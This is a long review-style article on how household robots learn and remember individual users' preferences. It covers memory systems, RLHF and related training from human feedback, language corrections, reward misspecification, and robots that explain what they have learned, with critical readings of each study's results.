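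When the user says something new, a language model decides whether to add an entry to memory or replace an old one. If someone wants a mug from their coffee set included in their morning routine, the robot can update that routine without searching its records of every past breakfast. Before a task, the system finds the relevant entries and rewrites them as ordinary sentences for the planner.

Adding the profile improved the results of all four models tested, both with one memory and with two. The gains were largest for routines. The planner still received the records of past tasks, including the one it needed, so the experiment doesn't show that a profile could replace them.

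In a test on 30 tasks, the researchers replaced those full records with summaries that left out the individual actions. GPT-4o did equally well, but Llama 3.1 8B fell from 63.3% to 43.3%. The smaller model had also been relying on the full records for examples of how to operate the robot.

MEMENTO's users are artificial. GPT-4o generated their routines to fit tasks from an existing benchmark, and some are unrealistic. In one, the user asks the robot to set up a candle for a cosy evening, and the robot puts it on a table. This counts as a failure because the routine requires the robot to put the candle on a chair first, then on a table. Learning such a rule tests memory, but few people would mind if the robot skipped the chair.

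### Finding the object that someone means

A robot may remember exactly which cup its owner likes and still be unable to find it. *PersONAL* (Ziliotto, Akkara and colleagues, 2025) tested this in more than 30 realistic simulated homes. The robot receives a written description of who owns what, such as that the red-brown plaid couch in the living room belongs to Zuri, and must then go to Zuri's couch. It doesn't have to infer anything about Zuri or search through old memories.

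The best method reached the right object 28.93% of the time. People steering the same simulated robot succeeded only 63.54% of the time, or 86% if they had seen a map of the home beforehand. The method's success rate fell to 20.00% in the hardest homes, where some objects had several owners.

Ziliotto and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the software that recognises objects. The language model could pick out the right description, but phrases about a particular person's belongings were often too long or complex for the recogniser. They also tested the system on a physical robot's map of a three-room office, where it located objects correctly in 5 of 15 cases.

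Lee, Park and Lee (2026) combined this kind of search with long-term memory in *Personalizing Embodied Multimodal Large Language Model Agents over Long-term User Interactions*. In their tests, a user first asks for an object, giving a full explanation, and later refers to it only indirectly. "Bring my trip to-go!" means a backpack for one user, headphones for another and a travel book for a third, depending on what each has told the robot before.

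The POLAR system gives each object an entry containing short statements about it, for example that the user took this backpack on a retreat last spring. It also stores notes from earlier searches, including which rooms were unpromising. When the user makes a request, POLAR retrieves the five statements closest to the request in meaning, identifies the object the user probably wants, and uses the search notes to plan a route.

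With GPT-5 as the underlying model, the robot reached the right object 8.33% of the time without any history. When one past interaction was enough to identify the object, POLAR raised this to 24.49%. Pasting 15 past interactions into the prompt, including the right one, gave 24.39%, so POLAR's organisation of past interactions made almost no difference for GPT-5 in this test. It helped some other models more, with GPT-4o mini improving from 13.50% to 25.30%.

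These scores combine errors of memory with errors of navigation, and should be read with some caution. Lee and colleagues don't report how many trials each test contained, and results such as 20%, 30% and 60% suggest that some had only about ten. Their table also lists a few route-efficiency scores of exactly zero beside success rates as high as 18%, which shouldn't be possible, because their formula gives any successful trip a score above zero.

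POLAR succeeded more often than the pasted history even when both had the right memory available. As in MEMENTO, the robot did not always make good use of a memory it had.

### Habits that change

A robot's memories may become outdated, for example when its owner buys new running shoes or starts taking a different bag to work. Lee and colleagues tested such changes, and POLAR dates its memories so that it can favour recent ones. With GPT-5, it reached the right object in 13.51% of these cases, compared with 7.69% for the pasted history. The best result with any model was only 28.12%.

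A real robot arm has done better on a simpler version of the problem. In *CarryOn* (2026), a user talks with the robot, mentions their sandwich preferences among unrelated remarks, and later changes their mind. The robot chose the right step under the revised preferences in 20 of 24 cases. The only ingredients were toast, lettuce and ham. The user stated each preference aloud, so the test covers whether the robot can remember and update preferences, but not whether it can infer them from behaviour.

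Inference is risky partly because a habit isn't always a preference. Someone may eat toast every morning because there is nothing else in the house. In PBP, software acts out each preference consistently, so a pattern in the recordings is a reliable clue. Real people's behavior also depends on whether they are tired, interrupted or out of clean plates. For text-based assistants, *HABIT-Bench* (2026) tests whether weak evidence collected over time is enough to treat something as the user's default, taking into account exceptions, lapsed habits and whether the user endorses the pattern.

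The robot can also check a guess before acting on it. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) describes a robot that learns which kinds of task a person wants help with. The robot watches and listens during the day, and a vision-language model, which interprets both images and text, estimates the physical and mental demands of each of the person's activities. A classifier then compares the tasks the person does alone with those they ask the robot to do.

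For example, a university receptionist may tend to ask for help with jobs that involve walking. When the receptionist says "assist the student", the robot considers several things this could mean. It gives each one a score for how well it fits the situation and another for how likely this person is to want help with it, then multiplies the two. Here, the highest-scoring option is to walk the student to the washroom.

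The classifier can infer the wrong preference. Someone may carry their own laundry because they enjoy the exercise or because they haven't thought to ask the robot, and both look the same in the training data. But the robot offers its best guesses as questions and lets the person choose, so a wrong guess wastes only a few seconds. Aliasghari and Nejat also train the classifier only on data from recent days, which lets it adapt if, say, the person hurts their back and starts wanting help with the laundry.

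## Training robot policies on human judgements of their movements

To change a robot's grip, speed or path, many researchers train its policy with RLHF, using people's choices between pairs of attempts. Notes in a planner's prompt have little effect on how the robot's arm moves.

RLHF takes more time and work with a robot than with a chatbot, which can write two answers to a question in seconds. A robot has to carry out both attempts, someone has to put the objects back in between, and a person has to watch the results. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that collecting 200 rankings for a single task took about a day. The policy then has to improve, normally by trial and error. This is easy in a simulator, but simulators handle soft objects such as a bag of chips poorly, and a real arm can break things during training.

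Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from each judgement. In some of their methods, the judgements record how a person likes a job done, while in others they record only that the robot was failing at it.

### Turning choices into a reward

Most of these methods rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers trajectory B to trajectory A:

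P(B preferred to A) = exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) calculate a trajectory's total reward, R, by adding up the rewards for its steps.

Suppose a slow delivery of a mug has a reward of 2 and a fast one has a reward of 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, so the probability that the person prefers the slow delivery is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. The remaining 27% is the probability that they choose the fast one, which allows for inattention and changes of mind. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so rewards of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, and equal rewards give 50%.

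In practice the rewards are unknown and the choices are known. Training searches for a reward function that makes the observed choices likely, by minimising this loss:

L = −Σ log P(chosen trajectory preferred to rejected trajectory)

If the person picks the slow delivery, that comparison adds −log 0.73, or 0.31, to the loss. If they pick the fast one, it adds −log 0.27, or 1.31, and training changes the rewards more.

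Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward function. It adjusts the policy so that preferred movements become more likely and rejected ones less likely, compared with an unchanged copy of the same policy. DPO needs no simulator, which makes it attractive for real robots, but it still needs many rankings.

### Teaching a robot what to look at

A reward function that works from video has to learn which parts of the picture matter and how to score them. With few examples, it can easily learn to use the wrong parts. When Tian and colleagues trained an ordinary RLHF reward on 150 rankings in a simulator, it focused on the robot's arm and the background instead of the objects the arm was pushing.

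Their method, Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL), uses all the human feedback to fix this. A vision encoder, the part of the system that turns each image into a list of numbers, starts with general training on pictures. The person then ranks videos in groups of three. Suppose two videos show the robot lifting a bag of chips by its edge and the third shows it squeezing the middle. Training moves the numbers for the two edge videos closer together and pushes the squeeze further away, however similar all three look on camera. The Bradley-Terry formula reappears here with distances in place of rewards:

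P(video j is closer than video k to video i) = exp(−d(i, j)) / (exp(−d(i, j)) + exp(−d(i, k)))

To measure the distance d, the software matches the frames of one video with those of another so that the total difference between matched frames is as small as possible, a technique called optimal transport. Once the encoder is ready, the reward needs no further human input. Each frame of a new attempt scores higher the more closely it matches a video of behaviour the person likes.

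The researchers tried this on a real arm with three tasks. They first trained a policy for each task on 100 demonstrations that included both good and bad ways of doing it. The user then gave 20 rankings of videos of the policy for each task. The researchers used the RAPL reward to produce 200 synthetic rankings from these, then trained the policy further on the synthetic rankings with DPO. The user judged the robot's behaviour as good or bad in 15 arrangements of each task. The table gives the share judged good.

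| What the user wanted | Before | RAPL, 20 rankings | Ordinary RLHF, 20 rankings | Ordinary RLHF, 60 rankings | 100 rankings labelled by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the cup by its handle | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Hold the fork by its handle and place it gently | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Lift the chips by the edge of the bag | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Averaged over the tasks, RAPL raised the score from 0.27 to 0.67, the same score achieved with 100 rankings labelled by hand. With 15 trials per task, a gap of 0.1 amounts to only one or two attempts, so RAPL's apparent wins on the cup and the chips are weak evidence. The evidence that RAPL needs less human effort is stronger, since ordinary RLHF gained nothing on average from the same 20 rankings.

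The 200 synthetic rankings give DPO enough examples, but they add no information about the user beyond the original 20. If the reward learned from those 20 is wrong, the synthetic rankings repeat the error. The policy could already produce the preferred movements before this training, and RAPL changed which movements it chose. RAPL might help much less when someone wants a movement that none of the demonstrations contained.

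The feedback in these tests was about how the robot did the task. The original policy could pick up the cup, but it put its gripper inside and touched the water. Hardly anyone wants a gripper in their water or a bag of crumbs, so this is a weak test of personal preference. The paper refers to "the end-user" without reporting how many people took part or whether any of them disagreed. A stronger test would give the same robot to two people with opposite tastes and check that it learned both preferences.

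### Learning from the moment a person takes over

Ranking videos is extra work, but someone supervising a robot already judges its movements by stepping in when it goes wrong. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) turn those interventions into training data for VLAs in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*. They called the method Action Preference Optimization in June 2025 and renamed it HAPO in the September version of the paper.

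An operator watches the robot and takes control with a hand-held device when it gets into trouble. The software marks the operator's corrections as desirable, along with most of what the robot did by itself. It marks the last 10 steps before the intervention as undesirable. That is half a second at 20 steps per second, the rate the researchers used to record demonstrations on the real robot. This is a rough way to assign blame, because a bad grip chosen two seconds before the operator reacted still counts as desirable.

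DPO does not fit this data well, because it compares two responses to the same situation. A chatbot can answer one prompt as often as developers like. Once a robot has knocked over a cup, nobody can return every object to exactly where it was and try a different movement. The researchers therefore adapted Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method from text that needs only a good or bad label for each example. It starts from how much more likely the policy now makes an action than the old policy did:

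r = log(π(a|o) / π_ref(a|o))

Here π(a|o) is the probability of action a given observation o, and π_ref is the old policy. Each action then has a value:

- λ_D · σ(r − z₀) if the action is desirable
- λ_U · σ(z₀ − r) if it is undesirable

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, z₀ measures how far the policy as a whole has drifted from the old one, and the two λ terms are weights. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total value. Suppose z₀ is 0 and the policy has become twice as likely to take some action. Leaving the weights aside, the value rises from 0.5 to 0.67 if the action was desirable and falls to 0.33 if it was not.

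The other difficulty concerns tokens, the units a language model predicts. The VLAs in this study divide each movement into numbered intervals and predict the number as if it were a word. When the right interval is 50, predicting 51 produces almost the right movement and predicting 200 could send the arm into a wall. The token probabilities don't reflect this, because the model treats 51 and 200 simply as two different tokens. HAPO converts each prediction back into a movement, measures its distance from the recorded one, and divides by the total for the batch to get w. It then sets the weights:

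λ_D = 1 − exp(−β_D · w) and λ_U = exp(−β_U · w)

The constants β_D and β_U control how strongly distance affects an action's weight. A desirable action gets more weight when the policy is still far from it, and an undesirable action gets more weight when the policy is still close to it.

Across four simulated tasks, HAPO raised the average success rate from 40.5% to 48%. Imitating the corrections without using the failures did not improve the average. KTO, which lacks the new weights, averaged 44.5% across the four tasks, although the paper reports 43.5%. Nearly all of the difference between KTO and HAPO came from one coffee-making task, and they tied on two of the others. The results therefore support dropping paired comparisons more strongly than they support adding the weights.

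Training on 20 trajectories with interventions raised a real robot arm's success rate at fitting a square piece onto a stick from 65% to 85%, or from 13 to 17 of 20 trials. With the stick in new positions, the training raised success from 25% to 55%.

All of these scores are task success rates. The operators intervened to stop failures, and nothing in the experiments depended on one person's taste, although the method's name includes the word "preference". Robotics research commonly uses the word this way. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026), which trains a VLA on ranked trajectories, describes earlier work that took its rankings from a teacher model, a cost formula or the order of frames in a video.

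HAPO could in principle teach a robot how people prefer it to move. An owner who grabs the robot's arm whenever it swings a mug past someone's face would produce the same kind of labels as an operator rescuing a failed grasp. The labels wouldn't distinguish between these two reasons for stepping in, though, and the owner would have to stand nearby and watch.

A higher success rate is also weak evidence that a robot is safer. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) surveyed research on long tasks for robot arms in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* and found limited evidence on safety at the stage where a policy chooses its actions. They accept alignment or robustness as evidence of safety only when a study ties it to fewer hazards.

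### Telling the robot what to change

When someone intervenes or picks one of two videos, the robot has to infer why. A sentence such as "move further from the cup" gives the reason. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns a reward function from such sentences.

The system first has to connect words with movements. Its training examples each contain two trajectories and a sentence describing how the second differs from the first. One network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, φ, and a language model turns the sentence into a list of the same length, ψ. Both lists describe positions or directions in one shared space. The loss is

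−log σ(ψ · (φ_B − φ_A))

It is small when the sentence points in the direction from trajectory A to trajectory B. "Move faster" thus becomes a direction from slower movements towards faster ones. The sentences don't yet indicate which movements people prefer. On new examples in two simulated settings, the direction was correct 84.9% and 82.9% of the time.

Later, a user watches one trajectory and says what should change. The system adds the arrow for that sentence to the trajectory's position to get the position of an imaginary improved trajectory. It then applies the Bradley-Terry formula as if the user had compared the two trajectories and chosen the improved one.

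The system also learns from the changes a user could have requested but didn't. Someone who asks the robot to keep away from the stove could have asked it to speed up, so distance probably matters more to them at that moment. The system therefore assumes that the user prefers the requested change to the others, and adds those comparisons to the loss. In simulation, using both kinds of comparison worked better than using either alone.

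A choice between two videos carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a yes-or-no answer. In the researchers' real-robot study, the sentences concerned three features, each of which could go up or down, so there were six possible messages and choosing one could carry up to about 2.6 bits.

Ten people used the system to teach a robot arm to fetch a spoon hanging above a pan in a model kitchen. Each person gave 20 rounds of typed sentences and 20 rounds of comparisons. Half started with the sentences and half with the comparisons. After every five rounds, they rated the trajectory that the system currently ranked best for them.

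The language method scored 23.9% higher on average than comparisons in the survey afterwards. Each round also took 11.3% less time, even with the typing, partly because users had only one video to watch. Nine of the ten users found the language method time-efficient, while only one said so of comparisons. Ratings of the chosen trajectories were also higher over the whole session, and the difference was statistically significant. But clicking on a video takes less thought than composing a sentence, and eight people found comparisons convenient while only six said so of language.

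These participants taught the robot what they wanted and judged the results themselves, so this study comes closer to personal preference than RAPL's or HAPO's. But it still left little room for taste, because two of the three features, picking up the spoon and avoiding the pan, were part of the assigned task, and only speed was left entirely to the user. The robot also chose from just 32 recorded trajectories. It could not interpret feedback about objects missing from its training data, and the researchers left vague requests, such as to be careful around the stove, for future work.

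People can't always describe what they want in words, such as how a four-legged robot should walk to seem playful. Clark, Hejna and Sadigh (2025), in *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, start with a rough description and use rankings to refine the result. The user describes a behaviour, and GPT-4 proposes four versions of it, each defined by a speed, a body angle and a type of gait. The user then ranks the four versions, and the system fits new settings to the six pairwise comparisons this ranking provides.

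Five people tried this with two behaviours of their own choosing. They preferred the result to those of competing methods about 77% of the time, and gave it 5.5 out of 7 for matching what they had in mind. When they could only describe the behaviour in words, the result scored 3.9, and further verbal corrections raised that to just 4.2. The exact figures are uncertain with so few people, but they suggest that words are useful for simple requests such as "slower", and comparisons for differences that are harder to describe, such as the one between two slow walks.

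### When giving feedback is tiring

For someone who has difficulty moving, answering question after question can defeat the purpose of having a robot. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, measured this burden with 10 adults who had partial or complete paralysis from conditions such as spinal cord injury, stroke and the motor neurone disease ALS. Their average age was 45. They watched recordings of a wheeled robot fetching things for a meal in an accessible kitchen, and gave feedback in three ways:

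- They filled in a questionnaire on how the robot should behave in seven situations. This took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average.
- They chose between pairs of settings. Covering every pair required 153 comparisons, and the researchers stopped each session after 30 minutes, when participants had completed about 41.
- They described in their own words what they liked and disliked, by speech or typing. This took 6 minutes 16 seconds.

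At that pace, all 153 comparisons would have taken nearly two hours. Participants also completed NASA-TLX, a standard survey of workload that covers mental demand, physical demand, effort and frustration, among other things. They rated free description better than comparisons on every scale.

Its advantage over the questionnaire was smaller. Participants reported lower mental and physical demand but slightly more effort and frustration, which the researchers attribute to one person who had just finished the comparisons and was exhausted. A short questionnaire may be good enough for a robot with three settings, but the researchers object that someone has to write a new one for every new ability.

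The comparison also favours free description, because few current systems would ask about every possible pair. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a review, describes robots that choose the pair they expect to be most informative, which can reduce the number of questions a person has to answer. Shankar and colleagues argue that even this demands too much of their users, but didn't test it.

The feedback in this study was about personal preferences for how fast the robot should move, how far away it should stay and how often it should announce what it was doing. One language model interpreted each person's remarks using a framework from occupational therapy and turned them into rules, such as keeping a greater distance when approaching from the side where the person feels unsafe. Another model checked the rules for logical errors. Participants and three occupational therapists judged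 the rules favourably, but no robot ran them. Everyone in the study could speak or type, so the results may not apply to people with more severe impairments.

Free description can also capture preferences that a simple reward function would miss. Shankar and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers a fast robot to a slow one and a silent robot to a talkative one, but is startled by a robot that is both fast and silent. A reward that adds separate points for speed and silence would score that robot highest, but the user can rule it out in a sentence.

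In several of these studies, the user had less to do because someone else had done more beforehand. Participants in the spoon study typed 20 sentences, after the researchers had collected 321 trajectories and almost 500 sentences. RAPL used 100 demonstrations per task in addition to its 20 rankings. A manufacturer could do this preparatory work once for thousands of homes. The 2026 review describes one way to do this for humanoids, using a single policy that takes the user's priorities as an input. The user can then change the balance between two aims without retraining the policy.

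According to *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for personalised robot arms, recent studies have tried many other ways of stating a preference, including natural language, a few examples, explicit formulas, recorded speech and lists of numbers.

### When the reward lacks what the person cares about

A person can give clear, honest feedback and still teach a robot the wrong thing. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes someone who pushes a robot's arm away because it is too close to their body. The robot tracks its distance from the table but not from people. The push happens to lower the arm slightly, so the robot infers that the person wants it closer to the table.

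The mistake follows directly from a common learning rule:

new weight = old weight − α · (feature after the push − feature before it)

The robot tries to keep the weighted total of its features low, and α sets how fast it learns. Suppose the weight on height is 1, α is 0.1, and the push reduces the arm's total height over the movement from 10 to 8. The new weight is 1 − 0.1 × (8 − 10), or 1.2. The robot now puts more weight on staying low, but it has learned nothing about personal space.

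Bobu and colleagues' remedy is to check whether the push makes sense as a request about height. Someone who wanted the arm lower would push down, and would need less force than a sideways push that lowers it only incidentally. The robot estimates

β = k / (2 · (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where u is the person's push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and k is the number of dimensions in the push. A wasteful push gives a low β, which suggests that the person meant something else, so the robot changes its weights less or not at all.

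Twelve people tested this by correcting an arm that carried a cup. When the correction concerned a feature the robot lacked, the new method kept its behaviour significantly closer to what they wanted, and they noticed less unintended learning. When the robot had the feature, the two methods performed about the same. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), a later paper by the same team, applies the idea to demonstrations too. In the 2018 study, the robot only avoided learning something false. It still didn't learn to keep its distance. To do that, it would need to ask the person what it was missing or find a way to learn new features.

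Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, train a neural network to learn the reward from whatever feedback a person provides, instead of listing features in advance. Demonstrations give it the outline of a task, corrections refine particular movements, and rankings show which attempts were better overall. The network can respond to anything in its input, including features no engineer thought of.

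A reward network can also respond to things that don't matter, as Tien and colleagues showed in a simulator. They trained networks on more than 52,000 comparisons per task, far more than any household would provide, and made sure the input contained everything relevant. A formula generated the comparisons, so they contained no human error.

| Task | Correct predictions on new comparisons | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
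|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the example trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward moving the spoon towards the back of the head instead of getting it close to the mouth. A spoon approaching from the front does both until it reaches the mouth, but after that the policy earned more reward by carrying the spoon past the face and behind the head. This policy scored 277 under the learned reward, while a policy that fed the person properly scored 124.

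A reward function can therefore predict a person's choices almost perfectly and still train a dangerous policy, because training takes the robot into situations that the comparisons never covered. Too few input features lead to the misunderstanding about the table, but adding more doesn't solve the problem, because irrelevant features give the network more coincidences to learn from. In the reaching task, performance improved as Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant features, such as the speed of each joint.

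Tien and colleagues recommend more varied examples and further rounds of feedback as the policy changes. A person who saw the simulated spoon pass behind the head would immediately reject the movement, and that comparison would add the case the original data lacked.

More feedback can't teach a robot a preference that depends on information it doesn't receive. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* points out that a user's preferences for a physical robot include how much force it applies. RAPL's reward uses only video, in which a gentle grip and a firm one can look the same until a bag of chips starts to crumple.

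## Robots that explain what they have learned about their user

A person can teach a robot for weeks without knowing what it has learned. For example, someone who pushes a robot's arm away from their body can't see that the robot has interpreted the push as a request to stay close to the table. If the robot told them, they could correct it straight away.

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea with a computer game. A person's "values" here are how much weight they give to each competing goal. The alignment is bidirectional because the robots estimate the person's values while the person tries to work out what the robots have concluded.

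### A game in which only the player knows the priorities

The player commands three robot scouts that must cross a map of 20 by 20 squares. A scout finds out what a square contains only when it comes close. The team can save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore the map and collect gold. These goals conflict, since a detour for gold takes time.

At the start, the game shows the player how much each goal matters, as percentages that add up to 100. Speed might matter most in one mission, while every goal except the gold might matter in another. The scouts don't receive the percentages and start by assuming 25% for each goal. The player can't steer the scouts or type in the percentages, so the scouts have to learn from the player's reactions.

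Each round goes as follows:

1. Each scout proposes a route and, in two of the three versions of the game, gives a reason for it.
2. The player forms an idea of what the scouts think matters, then accepts or rejects each route.
3. The scouts revise their estimate of the player's values. They follow the routes the player accepted and replan the others without asking again.
4. The next proposals reflect the new estimate, so the player can see whether the message got through.

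The scouts always propose the routes that rank highest under their current estimate. The most informative routes tend to be the ones with the most uncertain value, and Yuan and colleagues worried that proposing those would make the scouts look unreliable and hide what they had learned. If all three top-ranked routes avoid the suspicious devices, a player who cares about the devices can see the misunderstanding and reject the routes.

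### Treating feedback as deliberate teaching

The scouts interpret the player's answers in two steps. In the first, they take each answer literally, assuming that people tend to accept routes that serve their goals. They use a formula of the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, but it compares how good the team's plans are with and without the route, according to the estimated values. The scouts then adjust their estimate to make the player's actual answers more likely.

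The second step assumes that the player is trying to teach. With three routes to accept or reject, there are eight possible sets of answers. The scouts calculate how each set would have changed their estimate and assume that the player favoured the one that would bring it closest to the truth. They then make a further adjustment:

extra change = c · (change from the actual answers − average change from the possible answers)

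Here c is a constant, and the average gives more weight to the answers a good teacher would be likely to choose. Suppose the player's actual answers, taken literally, raise the weight on time by 10 percentage points, while the average increase is 4 points. The player has sent an unusually strong signal about time, so the scouts raise that weight further, in proportion to the 6-point difference.

People draw similar conclusions in conversation. Someone who asks for warm coffee probably doesn't want it hot, because they could have said "hot". The scouts don't know the true values they are supposed to compare against, so they use the result of the literal step instead, and a mistake in that step carries over into the next.

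*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) uses a simulated kitchen to show how a robot can benefit from expecting its user to teach it. A cook wants soup, but the robot believes the cook wants salad. The cook waits instead of adding spinach. A robot that takes this literally fails to work out the recipe. A robot that expects to be taught infers that a cook who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it switches to soup.

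With four possible recipes, the team made the right meal 97% of the time when the robot expected the cook to teach it and 46% of the time when it didn't. But the simulated cook behaved exactly as the first robot assumed. When the researchers made the cook's choices much more erratic, the success rates fell to 29% and 24%.

*Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021), on which the scouts' method is based, proves that under mild assumptions a learner can learn faster by taking the teacher's intentions into account. It also reports an advantage with human teachers.

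People aren't always trying to teach the robot. An owner may reject a suggestion just because the phone is ringing. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that it is worse to treat ordinary behaviour as teaching than to take a teacher's behaviour literally. Data from people who were teaching showed the same pattern. A household robot that can't tell whether its owner is teaching would therefore do better to take their behaviour literally.

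The assumption that the user is teaching fits the scout game, because the player knows that the scouts are learning and has little else to do. The experiment doesn't show how much the assumption helped, since the scouts learned in the same way in every version of the game.

### What explanations changed for the scouts and the players

Yuan and colleagues analysed results from 135 students, 45 for each version of the game. One group saw only the proposed routes. Another also saw a brief reason, for example that a route was among the best for saving time. The third group also saw the drawbacks, such as less exploration, and how the scouts' priorities were changing.

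| | Proposals only | Brief explanations | Full explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between the scouts' estimate and the true values | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Player's understanding of the scouts by the end | No improvement | Improved | Improved, and the most accurate |
| Average number of rounds | 15.4 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Average playing time | 20.8 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 32.3 minutes |

The match score is Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the order in which two lists rank the goals. It is 1 if the orders are the same, −1 if they are reversed and about 0 if they are unrelated. Ignoring ties, a score of 0.2 means the scouts ranked 60% of the pairs of goals correctly, and 0.5 means 75%. Guessing would get half of them right. The explanations clearly helped, but even the best group of scouts had about one pair in four the wrong way round.

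The researchers also tested how well players understood the scouts, by asking them to set four sliders to show what they thought the scouts believed. The scouts never saw these answers. Players who saw only proposals understood the scouts no better at the end of the game, after about 15 rounds of watching their choices, than at the beginning. From halfway through the game, players who got full explanations understood the scouts better than those who got brief ones. This is partly because the full explanations described the scouts' changing priorities, which is close to what the sliders measured.

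Games with full explanations took nearly ten minutes longer on average than games with brief ones, which were a single sentence per route, but the scouts did not learn significantly more. Yuan and colleagues suggest that players had no attention left to use the extra detail, or that accepting and rejecting routes was too crude a way to express what they had understood.

The researchers removed 13 players with unusual alignment scores before this analysis, seven of them from the full-explanation group. Excluding players based on the scores being analyzed can make a group look more consistent than it was.

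Explanations also made no significant difference to trust. The scouts always reached their destination, which may have given players little reason to distrust them. The study didn't test whether better alignment led to better results in the game. The game assigned the priorities, so the scouts weren't learning what the players themselves preferred.

### Finding what a demonstration left out

Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, point out that a good teacher has to keep track of what the robot believes, which may be too hard without help. But showing someone the whole reward function could overwhelm them, and they might still be unable to predict how the robot will act. The robot could instead mention only what it is unsure about.

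*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a way to do this for robots that learn from demonstrations. Suppose someone repeatedly guides a robot's arm to show it how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. Because they are concentrating on keeping the cup upright, they pass a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot could wrongly conclude that the person doesn't care about the distance.

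The problem is visible in the formula that Merker and colleagues use for the probability that a person demonstrates a particular trajectory:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ · θᵢ · φᵢ)

For each feature i, such as distance from the laptop, φᵢ measures the amount of that feature in the trajectory, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. The robot can learn only the product θᵢβᵢ from the demonstrations. If the person paid no attention to the feature, βᵢ is 0, so the product is 0 however much they care about it.

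To find features that the person may have neglected, the robot measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. Suppose the cup passes the laptop at 20, 50, 30, 60 and 40 centimetres, which gives a variance of 250. Some features naturally vary more than others, so the robot compares this variance with those from simulated demonstrations in which the demonstrator either controls the distance or ignores it. If a variance of 250 is five times as likely when the demonstrator ignores the distance, and both explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that the person neglected it is 5/6, or about 83%.

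Irrelevant features also vary a lot. In tests with extra objects on the table, GPT-5.2 therefore first picked out the features a typical person would consider necessary for the task, so that the robot wouldn't ask about irrelevant ones such as its distance from an apple.

The robot then fills in a sentence template, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations that focus on that feature. When learning, it gives the new demonstrations more weight for the laptop and the original ones more weight for everything else.

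This goes beyond the earlier work on misunderstood pushes, in which the robot could detect that it was missing something but couldn't learn what. But the feature still has to be on the robot's list. The robot can ask about the laptop only because an engineer or a language model has already suggested that distance from it might matter.

### Explaining compared with showing

Merker and colleagues tested the method with 12 people and a real robot arm that was learning to carry a mug. Each person taught it in three ways, and the researchers varied the order:

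- **No guidance:** the robot asked for demonstrations and gave no other information.
- **Watching the robot:** the robot first carried the mug the way it had learned to, then asked the person to show it a better way.
- **Explanation:** the robot named the feature it was unsure about, then asked for demonstrations that focused on it.

The neglected feature was distance from a person in one task and distance from a laptop in the other. Participants gave three demonstrations for each task. The researchers added these to a fixed set of earlier demonstrations, trained a reward function on the combined set, and measured how good the trajectories it scored highest were.

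The score rose by 0.021 with an explanation, but fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 when people watched the robot. The difference was statistically significant, but the 0.021 improvement is about 2% of the scale, which runs from the worst trajectories to the best.

Most of the benefit came from how the robot used the demonstrations. The explanation identified the feature the person was supposed to be thinking about, so the robot could weight the demonstrations accordingly. Without this weighting, the score fell by 0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When all three conditions used the weighting, the differences between them were no longer significant. In the other conditions, though, a robot would have had no good reason to use it, because it had no way to determine what the person was focusing on. The explanation therefore seems to have helped mainly by directing the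 person and the robot to the same feature.

The phrase "uncertain about distance to the laptop" was also unintentionally ambiguous. Some people took it as a request to show a safe working distance, while others moved the mug as far from the laptop as they could. These demonstrations largely offset each other, so the average distance hardly changed.

The explanations didn't make teaching feel significantly easier. Average workload was 25.6 with an explanation, compared with 28.1 and 28.3 in the other conditions. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred no guidance. Some of those who preferred watching found it easier to fix a movement they could see. But people who watched often misjudged which feature the robot had got wrong, so watching was less informative than an explanation.

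### Easier questions and several teachers

A robot that can identify what it hasn't learned about its user can ask a question instead of requesting another demonstration. In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot shows the person two movements, names the feature to focus on, and asks which movement they prefer.

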